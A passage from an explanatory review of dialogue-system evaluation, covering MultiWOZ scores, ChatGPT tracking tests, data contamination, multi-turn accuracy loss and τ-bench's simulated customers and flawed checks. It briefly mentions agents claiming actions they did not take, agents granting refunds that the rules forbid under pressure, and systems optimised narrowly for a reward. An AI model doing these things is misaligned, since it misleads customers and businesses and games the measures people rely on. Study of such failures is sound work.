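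| Source of the replies | Reinforcement learning | Different words | Different three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerks | – | 1,407 | 25,212 |
| SOLOIST | No | 615 | 7,923 |
| AuGPT | No | 608 | 5,843 |
| HDSA | No | 259 | 2,019 |
| SFN | Yes | 188 | 1,218 |
| LAVA | Yes | 176 | 708 |
| HDNO | Yes | 103 | 315 |

The three systems trained by reinforcement learning had the least varied language of the 13 systems. HDNO used about 1 percent as many different three-word sequences as the clerks. The low variety makes sense if the reward depends only on Success, because once a system can produce one sentence with all the right placeholders, learning another doesn't raise its reward. LAVA also had the lowest BLEU of the 13, so its wording had moved away from the clerks' as its Success rate rose.

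Repetitive language isn't necessarily a fault in a booking service. Someone who wants one train ticket may never notice it, and standard wording can be clearer than varied wording. Nekvinda and Dušek treat variety as a sign of how natural a system would feel over longer use, but none of these trials measured that. AuGPT had varied language and a high success rate with people, though its pre-training could explain both.

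### When a gain carries over

Some gains on component tests carried over to whole systems. Takanobu and colleagues built two pipelines that differed only in the model that extracts dialogue acts from the user's message. BERT had an F1 score of 86.2 on this extraction, and an older model, MILU, had 83.3. The pipeline with BERT completed 80.9 percent of simulated tasks, and the one with MILU completed 77.6 percent. The difference is barely larger than chance might produce, but the BERT pipeline also did better in the separate tests with one, two and three domains.

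Human evaluation in the eighth challenge supports the same conclusion. Teams 1 and 2 kept the general design of the organisers' baseline but replaced its language understanding model with BERT. Both had success rates about nine percentage points higher than the baseline's. They also improved some of the hand-written rules, so the gain can't all be attributed to BERT.

In another track of the ninth challenge, systems had to answer questions that the database doesn't cover. They had to recognise such a question, find the right piece of text and write a reply, which people rated for accuracy and appropriateness. *Beyond Domain APIs* (2021) reports that the score for finding the right text had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ranking, compared with 0.77 for recognising the question and 0.65 for a version of BLEU that counts only single words. The score for finding the right text was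 probably the best guide because a system that finds the wrong text can hardly give the right answer.

Even when only one component of a system changes, a higher score for that component may not bring more success if the score measures the wrong thing. In the pipeline with BERT and hand-written rules, Takanobu and colleagues replaced the store of recorded sentences with SCLSTM, a neural model that writes its own. SCLSTM had a BLEU of 51.6, against 33.1 for the stored sentences, but the share of completed tasks fell from 80.9 to 43.0 percent. SCLSTM sometimes left out a detail or added one that didn't belong. Such errors lower BLEU only slightly but can make a booking fail.

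The group found the same with three models that choose and word replies together. HDSA had the highest BLEU and LaRL the lowest, yet LaRL completed the most simulated tasks. Corpus Success ranked the models in the same order as simulated task completion. MDRG scored 61.0 percent on corpus Success and completed 19.2 percent of the tasks, HDSA scored 68.9 and completed 34.3, and LaRL scored 79.2 and completed 47.7, all in the same pipeline. LaRL had also trained with corpus Success as its reward, so a score can still rank models correctly when one of them has been optimised for it. But the success rate of LaRL's pipeline fell to 23 percent with people, and the study didn't test the other two models with people.

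When developers train on something other than the benchmark score, part of a gain in that score can carry over to simulated conversations. Before Lubis and colleagues added the critic's reward, their new version of LAVA had a corpus Success rate of 52.0 percent and succeeded with the simulator 31.9 percent of the time. With the reward, these rates rose to 67.5 and 39.4 percent, averaged over five training runs. About half of the corpus gain thus carried over to the simulator, even though the group had used corpus Success to pick the best version from each run.

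Pre-training on large amounts of text seems to have helped most. SOLOIST led three other systems on the recordings with a Success rate of 72.9 percent, against 70.1 for SimpleTOD. In a trial with people that used the setting of the eighth challenge, it succeeded 91.67 percent of the time, compared with 68.32 for the challenge's winner. Gao and colleagues call the two sets of results consistent, but SOLOIST is the only system in both, and its developers added it after the competition ended, so the evidence of agreement is weaker than that suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute SOLOIST's larger lead with people to the users' more varied language, which they say a system trained on many kinds of dialogue handles better. In one failure, it still didn't recognise the name "allenbell" as the place the user meant.

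A higher corpus score is reasonable evidence of progress if one part of the system has changed, the score covers what the next part needs, and nobody has trained the system on that score. Once the score is used as the training reward, a further rise is weak evidence of success with users, and the developer needs a test that the system was not trained on. Gao and colleagues likewise recommend corpus-based scores to track day-to-day development, and conversations with people before a system goes into service.

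## How do language models score on MultiWOZ, and what do the scores show?

Developers had built or trained all of those systems for tourist bookings. General chat models such as ChatGPT had no such training, and when researchers first tried them on MultiWOZ in 2023, they scored far below specialised trackers. But in English, people who attempted similar tasks with the chat models succeeded nearly as often as with specialised systems and were at least as satisfied, so the scores understated how useful the models were. Later research found that language models do much worse when a user spreads a request over several messages, a weakness the MultiWOZ scores had not shown.

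### The first tests of ChatGPT

*ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking* (Heck, Lubis and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on the 1,000 test dialogues of MultiWOZ 2.1, using its website in January 2023. The opening message described each slot, listed the allowed values for some of them and explained the task informally, without a worked example. ChatGPT then received one exchange at a time and had to report which slots had changed.

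ChatGPT got the whole dialogue state right in 31.5 percent of turns, while the best trackers trained on MultiWOZ were close to 60 percent. This was a strong result for a model with no training on the task. Earlier studies tested trackers on a domain left out of their training and counted only that domain's slots. ChatGPT averaged 56.4 percent on this easier measure. One earlier method, which used hand-written examples, scored about the same, and the best of the others averaged 48.7 percent.

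In *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, Hudeček and Dušek (2023) built a complete system out of prompts and tested ChatGPT and four smaller open models on MultiWOZ 2.2. At each turn, the model identified the domain and listed the slots that had changed. A program then searched the database, and the model wrote a reply with placeholders. In some runs, the prompts also included two similar examples from a small store of training dialogues. In others, the researchers supplied the gold state to test the replies separately.

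| System | Joint goal accuracy (%) | Success (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no examples | 13 | 31 | 4.2 |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 27 | 44 | 6.8 |
| ChatGPT, no examples, gold state | – | 47 | 3.8 |
| ChatGPT, with examples, gold state | – | 68 | 6.8 |
| Best specialised results (several systems) | 60 | 82 | 19.9 |

With examples in the prompt, the gold state raised ChatGPT's Success rate by 24 points and that of the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca-LoRA from 6 to 41 percent. Tracking the dialogue state was therefore a major obstacle, and Hudeček and Dušek suggest pairing a language model with a specialised tracker. ChatGPT's BLEU score hardly changed, even though the model completed many more tasks.

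The two groups tested much the same model without examples, yet one reports 31.5 percent and the other 13. They used different versions of the data, different prompts and different rules for matching values, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. The prompt alone can change a model's score considerably. King and Flanigan (2024), in *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs*, tried two published prompting methods on StarCoder, an open model trained mainly on program code. Adding one example of the expected format raised the model's joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ 2.2 from 15.7 to 24.6 percent with one method, and from 13.9 to 17.2 percent with the other.

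Training could also make up for a model's smaller size. *Towards LLM-driven Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) describes a smaller model trained to answer questions about one slot at a time. In tests on unfamiliar domains, its average score was within 2.4 points of ChatGPT's.

### What counted as an error

A tracker trained on thousands of MultiWOZ dialogues learns how the clerks filled in their forms, but ChatGPT had to guess this from a short description. When one user asked for a "high-end" Mexican restaurant, ChatGPT recorded "high-end", while the gold state has "expensive". A person would understand ChatGPT's answer, but a database search for "high-end" would find nothing.

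Such mismatches are easy to understand but were rare. Heck and colleagues found that ChatGPT ignored the list of allowed values for only about 0.1 percent of the values it had to extract. Other errors were much more common:

- ChatGPT failed to record about 28 percent of the values that the clerk had supplied and the user had accepted. In one dialogue, the clerk recommended the Autumn House and the user booked it for eight people, but ChatGPT left out the hotel's name. The prompt had not asked for such values, and the clerks themselves recorded them inconsistently.
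- It often noticed that a user was referring to something earlier without working out what it was. When a user wanted a taxi to "the restaurant", it recorded the two ends of the journey as "hotel" and "restaurant" instead of giving their names. (Both ChatGPT's state and the gold state also have the taxi going the wrong way, from the restaurant to the hotel.)
- It recorded too many "dontcare" values. After a user asked for a taxi from Pizza Hut, ChatGPT added that the user had no preference about the name of a hotel or the type of attraction.

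These errors matter less if the model that writes the replies can read the whole conversation, because it can still find the Autumn House there, but a separate booking program that receives only the state can't. ChatGPT did better than the specialised tracker TripPy on values that users stated directly, which are the most common kind.

BLEU, which measures how closely a system's wording matches the clerks', put language models at a further disadvantage. King and Flanigan list results on MultiWOZ 2.2 for SGP-TOD, which prompts GPT-3.5 with some hand-written sample replies, and PPTOD, a smaller model trained on the dataset. The two were practically equal at the task, with Inform rates of 82.0 and 82.6 percent and Success rates of 72.5 and 72.2 percent. But SGP-TOD had a BLEU of 9.2 and PPTOD 18.2, and this difference left SGP-TOD nine points behind on the combined score.

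A specialised model can imitate clerks more easily if they all write alike. *JMultiWOZ* (2024) describes a Japanese dataset like MultiWOZ, for which 18 trained clerks each handled whole conversations. A specialised model built on Google's T5 scored 42.3 BLEU on it, against 17.0 for a similar model on MultiWOZ 2.2. BLEU scores in two languages aren't strictly comparable, but the paper also attributes the difference to the clerks' consistency.

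The crowd workers' labels in MultiWOZ weren't necessarily the best training material. King and Flanigan had StarCoder infer states and dialogue acts from unlabelled MultiWOZ conversations, then trained a 3-billion-parameter version on the inferred labels. Its Success rate was 68.3 percent, compared with 61.7 percent when they trained the same model on the crowd workers' labels.

### Language models and specialised systems with people

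Iizuka, Mochizuki and colleagues (2023), in *Clarifying the Dialogue-Level Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, had crowd workers attempt MultiWOZ tasks with four systems. One interpreted the user's message with a BERT model and then applied hand-written rules. Another was TOATOD, a T5 model trained on MultiWOZ and one of the highest-scoring systems at the time. The other two followed Hudeček and Dušek's design, with examples in the prompt. Each worker held one conversation and judged whether it had achieved the goal. *JMultiWOZ* reports a similar trial in Japanese. The table shows the results of both trials alongside the systems' tracking scores.

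| Language | System | Joint goal accuracy (%) | Success with people (%) | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Hand-written rules | – | 74.4 | 4.00 |
| English | TOATOD | 64 | 66.7 | 3.72 |
| English | GPT-3.5 | 27 | 57.1 | 4.05 |
| English | GPT-4 | – | 76.2 | 4.00 |
| Japanese | T5-base | 59 | 65.8 | 3.55 |
| Japanese | T5-large | 77 | 75.0 | 3.82 |
| Japanese | GPT-3.5 | 25 | 24.4 | 1.95 |
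| Japanese | GPT-4 | 36 | 57.1 | 3.02 |

In English, TOATOD's joint goal accuracy was more than twice GPT-3.5's, a lead of 37 points, but its success rate with people was less than ten points higher and its satisfaction rating was lower. With about 40 conversations per system, the differences in success rate and satisfaction could each be due to chance. The trial is still good evidence that the lead in joint goal accuracy didn't bring a similar lead in completed tasks.

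In the Japanese results, by contrast, joint goal accuracy ranked the four systems in the same order as people did, with specialised systems ahead on both. GPT-3.5 had a joint goal accuracy of about 25 percent in both languages, but succeeded in 24 of 42 English conversations with people and only 10 of 41 Japanese ones. On a more lenient measure that gives credit for each correct slot, it scored higher in Japanese (0.82) than in English (0.51), probably because the Japanese clerks chose values from menus instead of typing them. *JMultiWOZ* attributes GPT-3.5's failures with people to its weaker Japanese and to early errors that it carried forward.

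*Do Large Language Models with Reasoning and Acting Meet the Needs* (Elizabeth, Veyret and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split between success and satisfaction. The researchers prompted a language model to write out its reasoning, call tools such as a database search, and read the results before replying. With a rule-based simulated user, this system succeeded in 28.2 percent of tasks using GPT-3.5 and 43.6 percent using GPT-4, while a pipeline with hand-written rules succeeded in 83.8 percent. Volunteers from the researchers' institution then held 95 conversations with the GPT-3.5 system and 95 with the pipeline. The language model succeeded in 50.5 percent and the pipeline in 60.0 percent, but satisfaction was 65.5 percent for the language model and 54.1 percent for the pipeline. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect that the simulator often misinterpreted the language model's replies.

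Real users can also clarify or correct things during a conversation, which a recording doesn't allow. In a small trial by Hudeček and Dušek, six people with a background in linguistics or language technology held 25 conversations with ChatGPT and considered 76 percent of them fully successful. They had to clarify or correct something about once per conversation. On the recordings, ChatGPT's Success rate with its own tracking was at most 44 percent.

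Satisfied users may still have received wrong information. Hudeček and Dušek inspected about 20 failed test dialogues for each of their models and found invented details, such as venues missing from the database, in roughly 10 to 20 percent of them. Iizuka and colleagues relied on the workers' own judgements, but workers in the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge had overestimated success when nobody checked the facts.

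Some failures came from the benchmark's format. One worker asked GPT-4 for the numbers and departure times of 19 trains, and it replied with a list of made-up placeholders that the program could not fill in. In ordinary use it would have written the times directly. Elizabeth and colleagues avoided this problem by having their models write complete replies.

These trials used models that are now several generations old, so the results can't show how well current models would handle the tasks. Researchers have also kept building specialised trackers. *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) still credits MultiWOZ with supporting much of the field's progress. *GEM* combines a graph neural network with a T5 model. For each turn, it identifies the domains involved and counts each one as a vote for whichever model handles that domain more accurately. *Beyond More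 Context* instead selects examples for a language model's prompt and compares the results with both specialised trackers and other language models.

The best results of 2025 and 2026 cannot be ranked together because researchers tested on different versions of MultiWOZ, from 2.0 to 2.4. *ESAinsTOD* also differs by measuring tracking as part of a complete system rather than separately.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

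MultiWOZ has been on the public internet since 2018, including on GitHub, and developers train language models on much of the public internet. A model trained on the test dialogues and their labels could repeat the answers without tracking the conversation. Hudeček and Dušek acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out.

Studies of other public datasets have found evidence that language models saw them during training. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) shows ChatGPT reproducing the first lines of CoNLL-2003, a collection of labelled news text that users have uploaded to GitHub several times. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, which did not include MultiWOZ. The models were more likely to do better than always guessing the most common label if a dataset was published before their training data was collected. Li and Flanigan found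 no sign that the older datasets were easier when they compared the scores of models trained specifically for each dataset.

King and Flanigan looked for MultiWOZ in StarCoder's public training data. They searched for user turns paired with state labels and clerk turns paired with dialogue acts, then checked the results by hand. They found no complete labelled dialogue, but they found 42 turns with state labels and 42 with dialogue acts. Of the turns with state labels, 36 were correct and 19 matched MultiWOZ word for word. Of those with dialogue acts, 21 were correct. Several of the turns came from GitHub discussions of faults in dialogue simulators. MultiWOZ has 71,522 labelled turns for each task, so StarCoder's training data contained less than 0.06 percent of them.

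To test whether even this had helped, King and Flanigan put the most relevant fragments into StarCoder's prompt. Its combined score fell slightly, from 35.0 to 33.1. This suggests the fragments hadn't inflated StarCoder's score, but reading a fragment in a prompt isn't the same as training on it, and a search for labelled turns would miss conversations that appeared without labels. The result also can't be extended to models whose training data is secret, including ChatGPT.

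ChatGPT probably had not memorised the gold states, since it got only 13 or 31.5 percent of them right. A very high score from a newer model would be harder to interpret, because many more papers and web pages now contain MultiWOZ dialogues and labels. Developers could change the names and requests in the test dialogues, as researchers did for earlier trackers, and see how far the score falls.

### The same request in one message or several

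A MultiWOZ score doesn't separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of doing it through conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) isolates the difficulty of conversation by giving language models the same instructions in different ways. It splits each of 600 instructions from existing tests into small pieces. One instruction is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

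Each model received the original instruction, a single message listing all the pieces, or a conversation that revealed at most one piece per turn. In the conversations, another language model played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit. The tested model could attempt an answer at any turn and needed only one correct attempt. The table shows results for three of the 15 models on two of the six tasks, writing database queries and writing commands for outside services. The second task is the closest of the six to making a booking.

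| Task | Model | Full instruction (%) | List of pieces (%) | Conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 47.7 | 25.9 |
| Database queries | GPT-4.1 | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Database queries | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Service commands | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 83.0 | 45.5 |
| Service commands | GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Service commands | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |

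Across all models and tasks, scores were 39 percent lower, in relative terms, in conversation than with the full instruction. GPT-4.1's average over the six tasks, for example, fell from 76 to 49. The stronger models lost about as much as the weaker ones. Scores with the list averaged 95 percent of those with the full instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The list also helps to check whether memorisation explains the loss. Li and Flanigan found that some models had partly memorised Spider, the dataset the database questions come from, but a model that relied on recalling the exact wording should have done badly with the list too.

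Laban and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to models answering too early. A model guesses missing details, proposes a full solution, and then builds on it even after the user has supplied the real details. A further test supports this. When the user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6 percent, but it scored 90.9 percent when it received the same list without the earlier conversation. The remaining gap of 14 points seems to come from the model having its own earlier answers in view.

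Corpus-based tests on MultiWOZ reveal little of this weakness. A model can carry forward its own errors in the dialogue state, but the test replaces its reply with the human clerk's before the next turn, so the model never has to continue from a wrong answer it gave the user. *Improving Multi-turn Task Completion in Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2025) also reports that language models succeed less often when a dialogue requires more calls to outside services, and attributes this to early mistakes affecting later steps.

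Laban and colleagues describe the problem as one of reliability more than ability. They ran each instruction ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). In conversation, the good runs were 16 percent worse on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Part of this result comes from the scoring. Four of the six tasks are marked right or wrong, so a model that solves a problem in six of ten runs gets the highest score for ability and the lowest for reliability. Still, the result shows that the models could often do the task in conversation, but not reliably.

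The simulated user is less helpful than most people would be. It supplies the next detail, but its role doesn't include pointing out that an answer rests on a wrong assumption, as Hudeček and Dušek's testers could. The models also received no warning that details might be missing. But the simulated user always ends up providing everything the model needs, and Laban and colleagues think the real losses are probably larger. Splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem in the two models they tested this way.

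People tend to be brief. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), paid workers wrote much shorter requests than a simulated user with the same kind of goal. A booking system may still have trouble with brief requests, even though its slots show which details to ask for. The models writing service commands also had descriptions of the services, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost almost two-thirds of its score.

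Newer models have improved only a little. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The biggest improvement was in writing Python programs, where some models lost only 10 to 20 percent.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that it comes from a breakdown between user and model, in which the model misreads what the user intends, rather than from a lack of capability. Their method significantly reduced the loss across several models.

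Training results also suggest that models have the ability to use details given over several messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. They first trained each model to wait or ask when details were missing. Then, without help from a stronger model, they trained it to answer at the end of a conversation as its original version would if given all the details at once. On maths problems, the trained models reached 92 to 100 percent of their original single-message scores.

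This is strong evidence that developers can fix the behaviour in this kind of test, but weaker evidence of general conversational competence, because the training conversations followed the same pattern as the test, with a user who reveals one piece of information at a time until nothing is missing. After the first stage alone, the models tended to hold back too often. A train-booking system needs to ask for the day if it is missing, but also to recognise when it has enough information.

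## Can simulated users and automatic judges stand in for people?

Testing whether a system asks for missing details at the right moment requires a user who reacts to it. Since 2024, testers have often had a second language model play the customer, while a program or another model judges the outcome. This makes testing fast and repeatable, but it can overstate how often a system will succeed with people, and the automatic verdicts often differ from people's judgements of the same conversations.

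### How τ-bench works

A widely used test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). It comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, which are language models that can use software tools as well as converse. The test has 115 tasks set in an invented online shop and 50 in an invented airline. Each business has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a policy, which is a document of company rules.

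One of the shop's tasks runs as follows:

1. A language model receives instructions to play Mei Davis, who writes very briefly. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts.
2. The agent receives the policy and the tools but not these instructions, so it has to learn from the conversation who the customer is and what she wants.
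3. The two exchange messages, and the agent looks up the order. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent should explain that returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchanges save $41.64.
4. Once she agrees, the agent calls the tool that records a return and fills in the order number, the item number and the payment card.
5. The simulated customer sends a stop signal, and a program scores the conversation.

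The score is the product of two checks, each worth 1 or 0:

reward = final database matches the expected one × replies contain the required information

The agent passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and both amounts appear in its messages. Otherwise, its wording and lookups don't affect the result.

This keeps much of slot filling. The order, item and card numbers work as slots, and one wrong value fails the whole task, just as one wrong slot fails a turn under joint goal accuracy. There is still one correct result, which somebody wrote in advance. But the agent has to state the actual amounts, whereas the MultiWOZ scripts accept a placeholder. It also has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, because the customer replies to what it actually said. Sometimes the correct result is a refusal. For example, the airline doesn't let passengers change a basic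 economy flight, though the agent can offer to cancel and rebook instead.

The earlier rule-based simulators picked stored sentences, but a language model writes its own, so the same instructions produce a different conversation each time. Yao and colleagues used this to measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the chance that k attempts would all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

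where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75 percent, a pass^2 of 54 percent and a pass^4 of 21 percent. GPT-4o, the best model in the original paper, completed 61.2 percent of the shop's tasks and 35.2 percent of the airline's. Its pass^8 for the shop was below 25 percent, which would worry a company that handles the same request thousands of times.

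The shop's tasks depend less on the policy than the design suggests. When Yao and colleagues withheld the policy document, GPT-4o's score on these tasks fell by only 4.4 points, apparently because common sense was enough for most returns and exchanges. Its score on the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent.

They also point out that a full score doesn't guarantee a good conversation. An agent that records the return without asking Mei Davis to confirm it breaks the shop's rules and still passes. As with joint goal accuracy, the agent gets no credit for checking that it has understood.

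### Newer versions and their scores

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have tools of their own. The simulated customer has a mock phone, and the agent must explain steps such as turning off airplane mode. The group also tested the agent operating the phone itself, to separate the difficulty of the problem from that of the conversation. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer than when it operated the phone, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Laban and colleagues had found a similar drop in performance when a user revealed a request in pieces.

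Sierra's *τ³-Bench* followed in March 2026. It added a bank with 698 internal documents for the agent to search, and spoken calls with accents, background noise and interruptions. The table shows how often some of the leading models of each period completed a task in a single attempt.

| Tasks | Model | Completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61 |
| Airline, 2024 | GPT-4o | 35 |
| Phone company, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 |
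| Bank, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25 |
| Spoken calls, April 2026 | Grok Voice | 67 |
| Typed version of the spoken tasks | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | about 85 |

Progress on the older tasks has been fast. Sierra reports that the best result for spoken calls rose from 30 to 67 percent in about eight months. AIMS's *tau2-bench*, a page in a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, lists τ²-bench as saturated, meaning scores are now too high to separate the best models. The banking tasks were much harder at their release. Even when given exactly the documents they needed, GPT-5.2 and its rivals had a success rate of at most 40 percent.

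### Faults in the tasks

Checking an agent against a single expected end state is a good test only if that state is correct and the agent has to do something to reach it. The 2025 audit *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that the second condition often failed, and that an agent that does nothing scores 38 percent on the original airline tasks and 6 percent on the shop tasks. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the expected database is the same as the starting one.

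GPT-4o's 35.2 percent on the airline tasks was therefore lower than a silent agent's score. GPT-4o was still more useful, since it completed tasks that required a change. But passing a refusal task does not show that an agent explained the refusal or even understood the request.

Other faults made scores too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the records of 13 agents and found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the airline's rules. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, so the agents must have averaged less than 2 percent on the faulty tasks.

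The search method explains part of that jump. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks would raise the average even if nothing was wrong with them. But they checked the suspect tasks by hand, and later discovered that *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had already identified many of the same faults. Princeton's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* now lists 24 tasks with known problems and points to a version without them. Princeton also deleted one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025, because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test.

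Sierra included corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others in τ³-bench, but weak checks remain. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) took the expected actions for 146 airline and bank tasks and made slightly wrong versions by leaving out a step or changing one value. For 89 tasks, the official check caught every wrong version. For 33, it missed at least one and caught about half on average. On 23 tasks, all from the airline, an agent that did nothing would still get full marks. The checks never rejected a correct version with a harmless difference, such as an extra look-up, so the faults this audit found all make the test too easy.

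Checking tasks before release seems worthwhile. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a successor with emotional customers, has 580 tasks in ten domains, and a manual review of them all found 101 that needed correcting.

The simulated customer makes mistakes too. Two annotators each read conversations from τ²-bench and found customer errors in 47 percent of airline conversations, 40 percent of shop conversations and 16 percent of phone company conversations. Most errors were harmless, but they made the task impossible in 13, 12 and 6 percent of conversations, respectively. Even a perfect agent would have failed about one in eight airline or shop tasks. Barres and colleagues attribute the phone company's lower error rate to the mock phone, which limits what the customer can do and report.

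### Do simulated customers behave like people?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people directly on all 165 original τ-bench tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States and had three of them play the customer in each task, following the kind of instructions a simulator would get. The agent, GPT-5.2, also attempted the tasks with 31 language models as customers.

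The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent of the time with simulators, according to τ-bench's scoring. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the user than with people. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models were bad at following the instructions.

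The conversations suggest why the agent usually had an easier time with simulators. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o. The totals show the same differences.

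| Share of the customer's messages that | People (%) | GPT-4o as customer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Include a polite expression | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Zhou and colleagues counted most of these with lists of words and phrases, so the figures are approximate. People were also blunter when something went wrong. After the agent opened the wrong booking, one person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested what the agent could do in the meantime.

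The researchers conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, since an agent has less to work out if the customer supplies every detail and never loses patience. But the researchers measured behaviour and success separately, so they can't say which of the simulators' habits affects success the most.

They also combined their measurements into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people. For each behaviour, with M as the simulator's rate and H as the human rate,

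similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 30.6 ÷ 64.3, or about 48. The index averages the scores for four groups of such behaviours with two other scores, one for how well the agent's success rates match and one for how well the customers' ratings match. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

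Telling a simulator to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. In a trial with 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal details gradually, hesitate and get frustrated. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human customers, like the crowd workers who wrote MultiWOZ, were playing a part and had no real parcel to return. So the 63.6 percent figure does not measure ordinary service, though it is probably a better guide to it than the simulators' figures.

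### When the customer and the database disagree

After each conversation, the human customer said whether the agent had completed the task. Customers judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures to be successful, compared with 67 percent of those it scored as successes. They judged the other 33 percent of τ-bench's successes to have failed or only partly succeeded. Customers were therefore no less likely to call a conversation successful when it had failed τ-bench's database check. Their ratings for efficiency, naturalness and overall quality were also almost the same in both groups.

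Part of the disagreement comes from correct refusals. In the survey, people could answer that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy issue, which it had clearly explained. τ-bench scored 81 percent of those conversations as successes. An agent that correctly refuses a request has done its job, even though the customer didn't get what they wanted. The 33 percent may include some of these refusals, so it may overstate the share of passes that were really failures.

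The database is a more reliable record of what the agent did, because an agent can say it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and the customer may not find out until the bill arrives.

Customers also can't be expected to know every rule, or to object when an agent breaks one in their favour. A customer who talks an agent into an undeserved refund will probably call the conversation a success. In 13 of the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, the customer pressed for something the rules forbid. GPT-4 Turbo granted these requests about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal.

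A customer may notice little of this, as one of the bank tasks shows. The agent asks a woman for her date of birth and address, tells her she qualifies for a rebate and files her application for a new card. Zhang and colleagues copied this conversation but left out the step where the agent records the identity check. She sees the same messages, but the official check fails the copy, as a bank would surely want.

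The customer's verdict deserves more weight when the expected result is wrong, as it was in some of the airline tasks, or when the customer has departed from the script. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 failed conversations between people and an agent in τ-bench's shop. It attributed 62.2 percent of the failures to the customer alone and 24.5 percent to the agent alone. In 45 failed conversations with simulated customers, the customer was responsible for 40 percent of the failures and the agent for 48.9 percent.

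Suppose the person playing Mei Davis decides to exchange the chair instead of returning the bottle, and the agent arranges it correctly. She is satisfied, but the database doesn't match the script. Cases like this could account for a good part of the 70.6 percent, though Zhou and colleagues don't break the figure down by cause. Real customers have no script, and a good agent should handle a change of mind, but a test with only one correct end state can't easily allow for it.

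### Changing the simulator, and changing the people

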